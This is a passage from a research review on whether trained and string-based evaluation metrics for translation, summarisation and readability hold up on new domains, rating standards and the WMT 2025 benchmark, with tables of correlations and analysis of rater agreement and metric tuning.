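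The table includes two versions of Prism, which also uses no human ratings. Prism uses a translation model to calculate how probable the output is, given either the reference or the source. Among the less familiar trained metrics, COMET-QE uses no reference, COMETinho is a smaller and faster COMET, and UniTE can use the source, the reference or both.

| Metric | Tau on WMT | Tau on abstracts | Gain on WMT | Gain on abstracts |
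|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-MQM (2021) | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET-DA (2021) | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET-DA (2022) | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| UniTE | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.081 |
| COMET-QE (2021) | 0.294 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
| COMETinho (2021) | 0.255 | 0.182 | 0.113 | 0.014 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
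| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Prism, with source | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |

All seven trained metrics lose some of their gain, and their average gain falls by almost two thirds, from 0.145 to 0.051. BERTScore drops only slightly, and Prism holds steady or improves. The LLM judges in the same study also do worse, but nobody outside their developer knows what text they were trained on.

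The assumption about string-based metrics is doubtful. BLEU's tau rose from 0.134 on WMT text to 0.213 on the abstracts, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100, so at least one of them depends on the domain. The result also depends heavily on which metric is the baseline. From WMT text to the abstracts, the gain of COMET-DA (2021) drops from 0.175 to 0.071 over BLEU alone, but rises from 0.169 to 0.184 over TER alone.

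Comparing the trained metrics directly with BERTScore avoids using the baseline. Their average tau is 0.070 higher than BERTScore's on WMT text and 0.007 lower on abstracts. COMETinho is ahead of BERTScore on WMT text and behind it on abstracts, and range restriction alone can't produce that reversal. The assumption about linearity matters less, because ratios lead to the same conclusion as differences. The trained metrics' average tau is 2.0 times the baseline on WMT text and 1.3 times on abstracts.

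However, the two sets of ratings differ in more than domain. The WMT ratings cover three language pairs and the biomedical ratings cover 11, with different systems and raters. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies of unseen domains confused the effect of the domain with noise in the human ratings in this way. To separate the two, the study collected 18,800 error annotations from several raters. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) summarises its findings as showing that raters' errors are independent of each other, while metrics tend to make the same errors and are still biased on unfamiliar domains. This better-controlled data also points to a real effect of the domain, but it doesn't confirm the size of the loss on medical text.

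### What limits COMET on medical text

Zouhar and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether COMET's weakness comes from its language model, the ratings it was trained on, or the way it was trained on them.

COMET is normally trained on direct assessment (DA) ratings and then on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) ratings. In one experiment, researchers retrained it on WMT ratings and measured its agreement with human ratings, using Kendall's tau, after different amounts of training.

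| Training on WMT ratings | Tau on WMT | Tau on abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| One pass through the DA ratings | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| One pass through DA, one through MQM | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| One pass through DA, eight through MQM | 0.323 | 0.270 |

The gap between the domains exists at every stage. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that COMET is a weak biomedical metric throughout, rather than a good one that gets worse. That seems right, but the table doesn't show that the ratings cause the gap, because the gap is already 0.047 before COMET is trained on any ratings. The first pass through the DA ratings then adds 0.206 on WMT text and 0.211 on abstracts, so by this measure training on WMT ratings improved COMET about as much on medical translations as on WMT's own.

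BERTScore and COMET can both run on the language model XLM-RoBERTa, so Zouhar and colleagues also tested the effect of continuing its pretraining on medical text, including three million lines of parallel English and German, and separately on news commentary. In both domains, BERTScore improved as the language model became better at predicting the text, but COMET got slightly worse. Prism also improved when it ran on a better translation model. If unfamiliar medical words had been COMET's main obstacle, the medical pretraining should have helped it too.

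A small number of biomedical ratings did help. COMET's tau on the abstracts rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 of these ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. Ignoring ties, the full increase means that COMET ordered 66.4% of pairs correctly, up from 64.4%. More than half of the improvement came from the first 1,000 ratings. WMT's MQM training data already has about 71,000 ratings, so the extra 1,000 must have helped because of their content, not their number.

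COMET may have learned more than medical language from the training ratings, though. The training and test ratings cover the same 21 systems, and many of both must have come from the same people, since each language pair had only two to four raters. COMET could have learned how strict these raters were, or which mistakes these systems tend to make. Testing it on new raters' ratings of new systems would show how much of the gain comes from the domain itself.

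Together, the last two experiments suggest that the ratings, not the pretraining text, limited performance on medical abstracts. On Swiss German, the limit was largely the pretraining text. Aepli and colleagues' metric gained most from further pretraining on dialect text, without any ratings of dialect translations. This difference makes sense because XLM-RoBERTa was not pretrained on Swiss German, while its pretraining text from the web must have included plenty of medical writing.

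Vu and colleagues worried that benchmarks resemble the pretraining text. For a trained metric such as COMET, the source of the human ratings matters too. A language model with much broader pretraining would not remove the doubt if those ratings still came from the benchmark's own domains.

### Evidence that trained metrics do transfer

COMET remained the best metric on the abstracts, though its lead was smaller. COMET-DA (2021) reached 0.284 there, ahead of Prism at 0.267, BERTScore at 0.227 and BLEU at 0.213. Someone choosing a metric for medical translations without any ratings could reasonably pick COMET.

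But someone choosing by the benchmark would not have picked the best version for the abstracts. COMET-MQM (2021) has the highest tau on WMT text, yet on the abstracts it falls behind both COMET-DA versions and the source-only version of Prism, which does worse than BLEU on WMT text.

Trained metrics also did well on Esperanto, which was not in the ratings they were trained on. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) had one person per translation direction rank three translations of each of 100 sentences. The table shows how often each metric agreed with that person on which of two translations was better. MetricX is a trained metric from Google.

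| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| chrF++ | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| COMET-22 | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| MetricX-24 | 66.3% | 70.8% |

The trained metrics lead in both directions, but the sample is small. Excluding two sentences with ties, each direction has 294 pairs. COMET-22's lead over chrF++ is about 11 pairs, which could be chance. MetricX's lead over BLEU in translation into Esperanto is too large to be chance. The paper's authors did the ratings themselves.

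Esperanto was also a favourable case. Both metrics' language models were pretrained on text that included it, and most of its vocabulary comes from Romance languages, as de Gibert and de Gibert point out. The test sentences were general rather than specialist text. The result therefore shows that what a metric learns from ratings can transfer to a new language that its language model already handles, which fits the pattern on Swiss German and medical text.

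### A metric built to withstand shifts

In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) expected that people would use their metric to score text that differed from its training data in both domain and quality. Translation systems improve, so a metric that learned from the mistakes of 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart.

To address this, they added a training stage between BERT's ordinary pretraining and the training on human ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies by deleting words, having BERT fill in blanks, or translating the text into another language and back. BLEURT then learned to predict automatic measures for each passage and its altered copy, such as their BERTScore and whether one follows from the other. This stage doesn't require human raters, so it can cover far more kinds of difference than a few thousand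 ratings do.

Sellam and colleagues simulated a shift in quality with WMT's 2017 ratings by keeping mostly poor translations for training and mostly good ones for testing. They increased this imbalance in steps by raising a skew factor from 0 (no imbalance) to 3.0 (the most extreme).

Without the extra stage, BLEURT fell behind BERTScore at a training-data skew of 1.0 and behind BLEU from 1.5. With it, BLEURT stayed ahead of both until 3.0. The training set also shrinks as the skew grows, down to 11.9% of its 5,344 ratings, so having less data may explain part of the decline. In practice, skew and a shortage of data would probably occur together, because a new domain usually has few ratings.

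A second test used a different task, WebNLG, in which systems write short descriptions of people, places or buildings from database entries, and people rate the descriptions for meaning, grammar and fluency. A version of BLEURT trained only on these ratings needed about a third of the 4,677 examples to beat the older metrics on most criteria. With the Wikipedia stage added, 836 examples were enough to make it competitive. After both the Wikipedia stage and training on WMT ratings, BLEURT roughly matched BERTScore without any WebNLG ratings.

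Matching BERTScore is a modest result for a trained metric in a new domain. Something similar happened on medical abstracts, where the trained metrics' average fell to BERTScore's level. BLEURT did worse than that average, with the lowest tau of any trained metric there. The version used may be part of the reason. BLEURT's tau was low even on WMT text, although a later multilingual version, BLEURT-20, ranked fourth of 20 metrics at WMT in 2022. The original was for English only, and many of the biomedical translations are into other languages.

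### Adapting a metric to new text

Recent studies have found that trained metrics are also weak on other kinds of text. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) used Russian–English translations of passages with memes to test three reference-free metrics that had been among the strongest at WMT. Their agreement with a human rater was close to zero or negative. The metrics tended to score translations highly when they stayed close to the source wording, while the rater preferred translations based on an analysis of what the meme meant. Only one person rated the translations, but noise in those ratings would not easily explain a reversed ranking.

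The evidence on informal writing is less clear. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared translations that systems produced with and without instructions about the audience and purpose. With instructions, an LLM judge's scores rose but XCOMET's fell. The two disagreed in 21 to 50% of cases on conversations and social media, and in about 10% on more formal text. XCOMET may have penalised good informal translations, as the study suggests, but scores also fell on chrF++, which is not a trained metric. The references were rather formal, which could have lowered both metrics' scores.

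One way to adapt a metric is to collect ratings in the new domain, as Zouhar and colleagues did. Hämmerl and colleagues looked for a cheaper method for localisation, which adapts software, manuals and marketing for another country. Translation companies rarely have many ratings, but they do have post-edits, which are machine translations corrected by a person. On one company's data, CometKiwi scored the corrected version higher than the original only slightly more often than chance.

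They used the post-edits in two ways. The corrected version and the original form a pair in which one should score higher, and training penalises the metric by

loss = max(0, 0.02 − (score of corrected version − score of original))

If the corrected version scores 0.80 and the original 0.79, the loss is 0.01. It falls to zero once the corrected version leads by 0.02. A program also used the corrected versions to produce artificial ratings in place of human ones. It scored each original against its corrected version with chrF++ and lowered the score if it detected a major error.

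Neither method was enough alone. Trained only on pairs, CometKiwi became better at choosing between two versions, but its scores fell within a range about 0.04 wide, so it could no longer compare translations of different sources well. Training only on artificial ratings made it worse at choosing between two versions on the company's data. Training on pairs, alone or mixed with artificial ratings, raised the share of correct choices by 6.1 to 13.8 percentage points across two sets of localisation data. The adaptation used 10,000 to 20,000 examples, less than 1% of CometKiwi's original training data.

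The metric still missed some errors. French typography requires a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, but CometKiwi's tokenizer discards the distinction, so a sentence scored 84.83 with or without the space. On a test of such details, CometKiwi was right on 45.1% of the company's examples and 30.1% of public ones. A modified tokenizer and the mixed training raised this to 64.1% and 46.3%. Adding 5,000 artificial pairs illustrating the same rules raised it to 89.6% and 86.1%, but made the metric somewhat worse at recognising real corrections. Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that the human editors don't apply the rules consistently. A simple program that checks for the space may work better than more training.

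Adaptation can also make a metric worse outside the new domain. Most of the adapted versions did worse than the original CometKiwi on ACES, a large collection of general translation errors. Pretraining on Swiss German alone had similarly harmed a metric's results on Chinese.

Post-edits are also unavailable in some domains. In *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues that reference-free metrics are especially vulnerable to new domains because they depend on scarce expert ratings. The same researcher developed an approach that needs only existing human translations from the domain. A machine translation system translates the source texts again, TER compares its output with the human translations, and the metric is trained on these scores in stages, from general text to the target domain.

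Both kinds of artificial rating come from string-based metrics, which limits what a metric can learn from them. On the medical abstracts, TER agreed with the raters less than any other string-based metric did, with a tau of 0.100, so its scores are a poor training target there. For medical text, collecting 1,000 expert ratings may be a better use of effort.

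## When raters in a new field care about different errors

COMET scored medical abstracts more accurately after Zouhar and colleagues trained it on medical linguists' ratings, but not after they trained its language model on more medical text. This may be because ratings, unlike raw text, reflect which errors a field considers serious.

### Changed text and changed standards

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two ways new data can differ from training data. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes. For a metric, the input is the text being scored, together with its source or reference, and the label is the human score. Misspelt references and new drug names change the input. Concept shift occurs when two groups of raters would score the same text differently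 because they apply different criteria.

Better vectors cannot fix a change of standard. Suppose that raters in one field give an output a score of a, and raters in another give it b. A metric that has no information about the field must give a single score m, and its average squared error over the two fields is

[(m − a)² + (m − b)²] / 2 ≥ (a − b)² / 4

If a is 80 and b is 20, the best choice for m is 50, which is 30 points off in both fields. A constant difference in strictness doesn't affect a correlation, but the correlation falls when the two groups would rank the outputs differently.

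Take two sentences from an imaginary insurance policy:

- The insurer pays if the driver holds a licence.
- The insurer pays unless the driver holds a licence.

The two sentences share eight of their nine words, and "if" and "unless" are common in any pretraining text. Oliva and colleagues warn that embeddings may represent sentences with opposite meanings as similar. Any careful rater would notice the error, but someone rating general quality might take off a few points where a lawyer would give the lowest score. A metric trained on the general-quality ratings would learn the smaller penalty.

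Sometimes only a specialist would notice an error. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) point out in *JUDGEBERT* that "automobile" and "vehicle" are interchangeable in everyday language but not in Quebec law. There, a vehicle can also be human-powered, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile.

### The same summaries under different standards

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the rating criteria is to have people rate the same outputs by different criteria. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) did this with 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Workers from a single pool scored each summary from 1 to 5, once for how well it covered the article's important content and once for how closely it matched a human-written reference. The systems' average scores on the two criteria were weakly negatively correlated (Pearson's r = −0.247).

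A metric that perfectly reproduced one set of average ratings would therefore have a correlation of −0.247 with the other, even though both sets cover the same text. With only 12 systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.72 to 0.38, so the two standards may be unrelated rather than opposed.

Individual raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.22 for the article-based scores and 0.27 for the reference-based ones. But each system's average came from 300 ratings, which cancels much of the noise, and the reference-based averages correlated at 0.762 with a separate count of how many facts from the reference each summary contained. Length explains more of the conflict between the two kinds of scores than rater noise does. Longer summaries scored better against the article (r = 0.875) and worse against the reference (r = −0.550),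 and the references were shorter than any system's average summary.

Different people can also bring different standards to the same task. On SummEval, another set of rated news summaries, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.398 to 0.798 among experts and 0.48 to 0.51 among crowd workers, but at most 0.247 between the two groups, though some crowd workers may simply have misunderstood the task. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) examines how well summaries meet individual readers' needs. Automatic metrics agreed with those readers barely better than chance, with an average alpha of 0.049.

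Studies of specialist fields rarely keep the text fixed like this, so when a metric does badly in such a field, the cause could be unfamiliar vocabulary, a different standard or poor agreement among raters.

### Legal meaning in insurance contracts

Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students rated how well each simplification preserved the legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10. They first chose a band: 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for plainly wrong. They then started from the top of the band and subtracted a point for each legal error, such as an omitted coverage limit or an invented right.

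The table covers the roughly 90 passages in the test set. Beauchemin and colleagues trained the JUDGEBERT metric on the students' ratings of other passages.

| Metric | Pearson's r | Scored above the raters |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 82% |
| LENS | 0.38 | 30% |
| Coverage | 0.19 | 28% |
| MeaningBERT | 0.17 | 82% |
| SBERT, English | 0.13 | 77% |
| SBERT, multilingual | 0.06 | 78% |
| QuestEval | −0.05 | 28% |
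| JUDGEBERT | 0.74 | 0% |

The paper concludes that the existing metrics regularly score too high, but only four of the seven did so in most cases. The result also depends on how the scores were converted to a common scale. For example, a BERTScore of 0.85 became 8.5 out of 10, even though BERTScore seldom gives related sentences a low score. Scores that are too high would still matter to an insurer who published every simplification above a fixed cut-off. JUDGEBERT scored too high in 0% of cases, which is odd because a model fitted to ratings would normally score too high about as often as too low.

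The students barely agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.10. Two of them gave the lowest score much more often than the other three. A consistent difference in strictness lowers alpha but has little effect on how the average ratings rank passages. JUDGEBERT's correlation of 0.74 on passages outside its training data also suggests that the averages are far from random. Poor agreement therefore probably doesn't fully explain why five of the seven existing metrics had correlations below 0.2.

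The study cannot separate the other two explanations. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that six of the seven metrics use English language models, although the text was French. The multilingual metric did no better, which is slight evidence that language was not the only problem. JUDGEBERT combines a French model with legal ratings, so its success doesn't show which of the two helped. Running BERTScore with a French model would test the first explanation, and having ordinary French speakers rate the same simplifications for general meaning would test the second.

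In a further experiment, Beauchemin and colleagues added 594 artificial pairs, half of them identical sentences and half unrelated ones. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94, even though its typical error grew from 3.6 to 5.1 points out of 10. The easy pairs inflated the correlation, just as one very bad system can when metrics are tested on translation.

### Readability on five kinds of text

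Readability metrics estimate how hard a text is to understand, usually without a reference. Many are simple formulas. SMOG, for example, estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the number of words with three or more syllables:

SMOG = 1.043 × √(long words × 30 / sentences) + 3.1291

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 metrics on five English datasets whose human labels mean different things. For 180 summaries of scientific papers, the label is the level of complexity that a science writer aimed for. For 1,000 excerpts from CLEAR, a collection of literary and informational texts, the label comes from readers' choices between pairs of texts. Two sets of answers to "why" questions, 897 by GPT-4 and 117 curated by people, are labeled as elementary, high-school or graduate level. For 2,295 school science texts, the label is the grade level.

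The table gives Kendall's tau, which is positive when higher scores go with harder text. The numbers in brackets rank the metrics by the strength of their correlation, calculated from the published figures.

| Metric | Science summaries | CLEAR | GPT-4 answers | Curated answers | School texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOG | 0.14 (20) | 0.38 (7) | 0.37 (14) | 0.59 (5) | 0.37 (12) |
| Number of words | 0.16 (16) | 0.06 (23) | 0.46 (7) | 0.15 (20) | 0.28 (18) |
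| Number of sentences | 0.25 (12) | −0.23 (18) | 0.38 (13) | −0.07 (21) | 0.09 (21) |
| LLM judge, no examples | 0.57 (2) | 0.50 (3) | 0.49 (4) | 0.73 (1) | 0.60 (2) |

SMOG drops from fifth place to twentieth, and word count is seventh on GPT-4's answers but last on CLEAR. Neither metric uses a language model, so gaps in pretraining cannot explain these changes in rank.

The different labels may contribute, but some of the movement clearly comes from the texts. GPT-4's answers for advanced readers tended to be longer, so harder texts had more sentences. In CLEAR, easier texts had more sentences, probably because the excerpts are similar in length, so those with more sentences have shorter ones.

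In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) tested eight formulas on 60 summaries from the same source as the science summaries, but used readers' own ratings of how easy each one was. The seven formulas that appear in both studies ranked in almost the same order, with Dale–Chall best and Linsear Write worst. Judging the formulas by the reader's experience instead of the writer's intention therefore made little difference to which ones did well, although the correlations were generally weaker. This suggests that the texts were the main reason for the changes in rank, but the two standards are closely related, and a less similar pair might have reordered the formulas.

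Flesch–Kincaid, the formula that Cachola and colleagues found most often in research on plain-language summaries, had a Pearson correlation of only 0.16 with the readers' ratings. Such formulas don't account for whether a summary explains its difficult terms. For example, one summary contained the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained it as a very serious lung disease. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most formulas put it at college level or above. Belem and colleagues also found that people mention analogies and the topic itself when they explain their judgments, and counting syllables doesn't measure either of these.

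### Summaries of medical evidence

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning from medicine. The systems in the study read the abstracts of many clinical studies and wrote a conclusion like that of a systematic review. Two annotators with biomedical training compared 597 summaries from six systems with the human-written conclusions. They checked whether each summary covered the same patients, treatment and outcome as the human-written conclusion, and whether it agreed with that conclusion on whether the treatment helped, harmed or had no effect. Five raters also compared summaries in pairs, making 452 choices in total.

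The standard metrics were almost useless here. ROUGE, a metric for summaries that counts shared word sequences, had a correlation of 0.007 with agreement on the direction of the effect, and BERTScore had a correlation of 0.036. BERTScore ranked the system SciSpace first, but the raters ranked it last. The raters' preferred system came fifth of six on both metrics.

This study gives more evidence about the cause than the legal study does. The annotators agreed well on the direction of the effect, with Cohen's kappas (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.85 for the references and 0.78 for the outputs, so noisy ratings do not explain correlations near zero. They agreed much less on whether the outcomes matched, with a kappa of 0.24, so results on that point are less certain.

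Vocabulary is also an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues tested a metric built on a biomedical language model, and it ranked the six systems exactly as two general-purpose metrics did. Its scores correlated slightly better with whether patients, treatments and outcomes matched (0.142, against 0.053 and 0.066), but no better with whether the direction of the effect matched.

That leaves the standard as the most plausible cause, and Wang and colleagues note that ROUGE does track human preferences for news summaries. But nobody rated the medical summaries by a news standard, and the systems also repeated stock phrases from their training data. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries. A phrase such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" matches many references word for word, whether or not it is true of the treatment.

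### Later work on medical summaries

The 2023 result does not hold for every medical summary. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025) had experts rate summaries by GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral-7B on 27 topics. ROUGE correlated at 0.59 with the experts' ratings of factual accuracy and BERTScore at 0.56, while several metrics designed to measure accuracy did worse. The systems were newer than those in the 2023 study, and both the experts and the metrics compared the summaries with the source studies instead of a human-written conclusion. Either or both of these differences could explain the higher correlations.

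Human-written conclusions may be a poor target, since the experts preferred them in only 20% of paired comparisons. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) also found problems with human-written references. Across 200 hospital admissions, only 18.8% of the facts in doctors' discharge summaries had support in the notes that the language models received. Much of the rest may reflect decisions that doctors made at discharge. A system that reproduced every supported fact would still miss about four fifths of the facts in the reference, and a similarity-based metric would penalise it for omitting facts that its input did not support. The exact share is uncertain because an LLM pipeline checked the facts.

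A good summary for patients adds explanations that the source lacks. *PlainQAFact* (2025) tested existing accuracy metrics on *FactPICO* (2024), a set of plain-language medical summaries with expert annotations, and found that the metrics were insensitive to whether the added information was correct.

Metrics designed around a field's own criteria can do better. *MAPLE* (2026) reports strong correlations with human judgments of 160 medical summaries for metrics that check, among other things, whether each statement can be traced to evidence. The two annotators answered the same checklist questions as the programs, and the paper combined their answers with the same formulas. The correlations therefore show that a program can apply the checklist much as people do, but they don't show that the checklist covers what doctors need.

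### Reviews across tasks

Oliva and colleagues' review describes similar reversals within a single family of metrics. In one study of news summaries, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, was the weakest version of ROUGE, and ROUGE-4, which counts four-word sequences, was the strongest. A later study on different data found that ROUGE-1 was the best. For scientific articles, longer sequences worked better. For generated computer code, ROUGE-4 and BLEU did not reflect whether the code was correct, and simple edit distance agreed better with human raters.

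A metric's agreement with raters also varies between datasets when the raters' standard stays the same. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* applied its count of reference facts to three datasets. At the level of single summaries, ROUGE-1's tau was 0.468 on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.439 on chat dialogues and 0.293 on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. The paper suggests that XSum's references have more complex structures. So a drop of this size between two fields would not be enough to show that their raters care about different errors.

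## What happened when the main translation benchmark changed in 2025

Metric rankings also change when WMT changes its benchmark. In 2024, trained metrics led the yearly comparison. In 2025, the organisers used a harder and more varied test, and chrF and two embedding-based metrics agreed with human ratings of single passages better than every trained metric did. The organisers used the same statistics and many of the same metrics in both years, so the new texts, systems and ratings must be the main reason for the change. But these changed in several ways at once, and the organisers could test only some of the possible explanations.

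### The 2024 result

*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 metrics on translations from English into German, English into Latin American Spanish and Japanese into Chinese. Experts had rated the translations with MQM. A metric's overall score was the average, over the three language pairs, of its soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) for systems and its tie-calibrated accuracy for segments.

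The trained metrics MetricX-24 and XCOMET scored 0.721 and 0.719, and COMET-22 scored 0.688. YiSi-1, an embedding-based metric similar to BERTScore, scored 0.630, followed by BERTScore at 0.617, chrF at 0.608 and BLEU at 0.589. Freitag and colleagues concluded that trained metrics still work well when language models write the translations. They also found that metrics that use a language model beat string-based ones on all four kinds of text tested: news, literature, speech and social media.

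The segment scores are weaker evidence for this than the overall ranking. For Spanish, all 26 metrics scored between 0.680 and 0.689. The source-only sentinel, which treats every pair of translations as a tie, scored 0.680. About 68% of the pairs therefore had tied human scores, and no metric did much better than the sentinel. For German, the output-only sentinel scored 0.517 and COMET-22 scored 0.482, so a metric could do well on this benchmark without comparing the translation with the source or a reference.

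### A harder and broader test

The table lists the main differences between the two benchmarks, drawing on Freitag and colleagues for 2024 and on Lavie and colleagues for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language pairs | 3 | 16 |
| Source texts | News, literature, speech, social media | The same kinds, but a program picked hard passages |
| Length | About 2.4 sentences per English passage | Longer, paragraph-like passages |
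| Ratings | MQM | ESA for 14 pairs, MQM for 2 |
| Passages rated | A subset | The half on which outputs differed most, by chrF |
| Systems | Entries with the best automatic scores | Around 20 per pair, of more varied quality |

The kinds of text stayed the same, so this is not simply a case of metrics being applied to an unfamiliar domain. The languages changed much more, and now included Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian in Cyrillic script. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* relied on chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody knew how reliable the other metrics were for those languages.

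### The reversal

The 2024 figures below are averages over the three language pairs, calculated from the published scores. The 2025 figures are the organisers' averages over the 14 pairs with references. MetricX refers to the version entered that year.

| Metric | Segments, 2024 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2024 | Systems, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.525 | 0.558 | 0.734 | 0.791 |
| chrF | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.699 | 0.789 |
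| BERTScore | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.712 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.515 | 0.543 | 0.663 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | 0.554 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.709 |
| MetricX | 0.585 | 0.530 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| Output-only sentinel | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.739 | 0.572 |
| CometKiwi | 0.547 | 0.484 | 0.734 | 0.526 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.515 | 0.193 | 0.511 | 0.509 |
| LLM judge, GPT-4.1 | – | 0.489 | – | 0.849 |

YiSi-1's new lead over COMET-22 on segments is small. YiSi-1 was right on 1.9 more pairs in every hundred in 2025, whereas COMET-22 had been right on 2.9 more in 2024. The change was larger for whole systems, where COMET-22 went from 0.124 above chrF to 0.080 below it.

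Access to a reference translation explains some of the ranking. Every metric that beat COMET-22 on segments in 2025 compares the output with a reference. TASER, a judge that runs on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.549 with references and 0.499 without them, so part of CometKiwi's weakness probably comes from working without references.

But the output-only sentinel has no reference either, and it scored slightly higher than CometKiwi. CometKiwi also receives the source, but it seems to have gained little from it. The sentinel did have the advantage of training on ratings up to 2022. For whole systems, CometKiwi scored 0.526, barely above the 0.509 of the source-only sentinel, which gives every system the same score. CometKiwi would have given a developer almost no help in choosing between systems on this data, although it had reached 0.734 a year earlier.

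### Judges that rank systems well and passages badly

In 2025, GPT-4.1 ranked translation systems better than any other metric, but on individual segments it did worse than the output-only sentinel, a metric that sees only the translation. Other LLM judges had a wider gap between their system and segment scores. Claude 4 scored 0.833 on systems and 0.352 on segments, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.797 and 0.368.

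Ties probably explain much of this. The source-only sentinel's 0.193 on segments means about 19% of the pairs had tied human scores. A metric that produced random scores with many decimals would never tie. It would put about half of the remaining 81% in the right order by chance and get about 0.40, more than Claude 4 did. Claude 4's averaged scores are among the best at ranking systems, which would be hard to explain if its scores for individual passages were really worse than random.

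A more likely reason is that judges often give round numbers. Suppose raters prefer one translation in each of ten pairs. A judge gives both translations 85 in five of the pairs, and scores the preferred translation higher in four of the other five. Its accuracy is 40%, because no threshold can separate two equal scores. If a program broke the five ties at random, the accuracy would rise to 65% on average, although the judge's scores would be no more informative. Averaging a system's scores over hundreds of passages avoids this problem.

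The low segment scores still matter to a user choosing between two translations of one passage, because a tie doesn't help them choose. But the scores don't show that judges are often wrong when they give one translation a higher score. A different prompt or scoring method may also improve the scores. GEMBA-v2, which uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, got 0.533 on segments and 0.811 on systems.

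### Systems tuned to a metric

Some of the translation systems in the 2025 test had probably used metrics during training or to choose among several drafts. This makes a metric overrate them, as the earlier model of a metric's score shows. Let the score again be m = q + e, where q is the true quality and e is an independent error, and let both have a spread of 1 among a system's drafts.

1. The system writes ten drafts of each passage and submits the one with the highest m.
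2. The highest of ten normally distributed values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The spread of m is √2, so the submitted draft scores 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 points above the average draft.
3. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of m, so each supplies half of the gain. The translation is really 1.09 points better, and the metric's error is 1.09 points higher.

The metric shows twice the system's real improvement. Averaging doesn't remove this error because it occurs on every passage. A metric whose errors are unrelated, as chrF's may largely be, would show only the real gain.

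Lavie and colleagues tested this explanation by recalculating system-level agreement without the systems that developers had probably tuned. The remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | SPA, all systems | SPA, tuned systems removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
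| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Output-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

COMET-22's deficit to chrF shrinks from 0.080 to 0.016. chrF and YiSi-1 hardly change, so the remaining systems were probably not just easier to tell apart. Tuning seems to explain most of COMET-22's deficit for whole systems. It does not explain why COMET-22 lost its large 2024 lead over chrF, since the two metrics end up roughly level. It also explains almost none of CometKiwi's poor result.

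The output-only sentinel gained the most, although probably no one tuned a system to it. It was trained on the same WMT ratings as COMET, so it may reward the same features, in which case tuning a system to COMET would inflate its scores on both. The organisers warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in training it. If this explains the sentinel's gain, the warning should also cover metrics trained on the same ratings.

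In this test, Lavie and colleagues separated the systems by type without direct evidence of how developers had trained each one. They also compared only whole systems, so the test provides little evidence about the reversal on segments.

### Good and poor references

String-based and embedding-based metrics depend heavily on the reference, so its quality could affect their rank. The raters scored the human references along with the systems' outputs. In five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, the reference was alone in the top group. In three others it ranked much lower, at 9th to 11th of 19 for Russian, 11th to 13th of 19 for Chinese, and 9th to 12th of 21 for Czech–German.

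Average SPA was lower on the pairs with poor references than on those with good ones, by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.148 for BERTScore. It was only 0.043 lower for COMET-22, which also receives the source.

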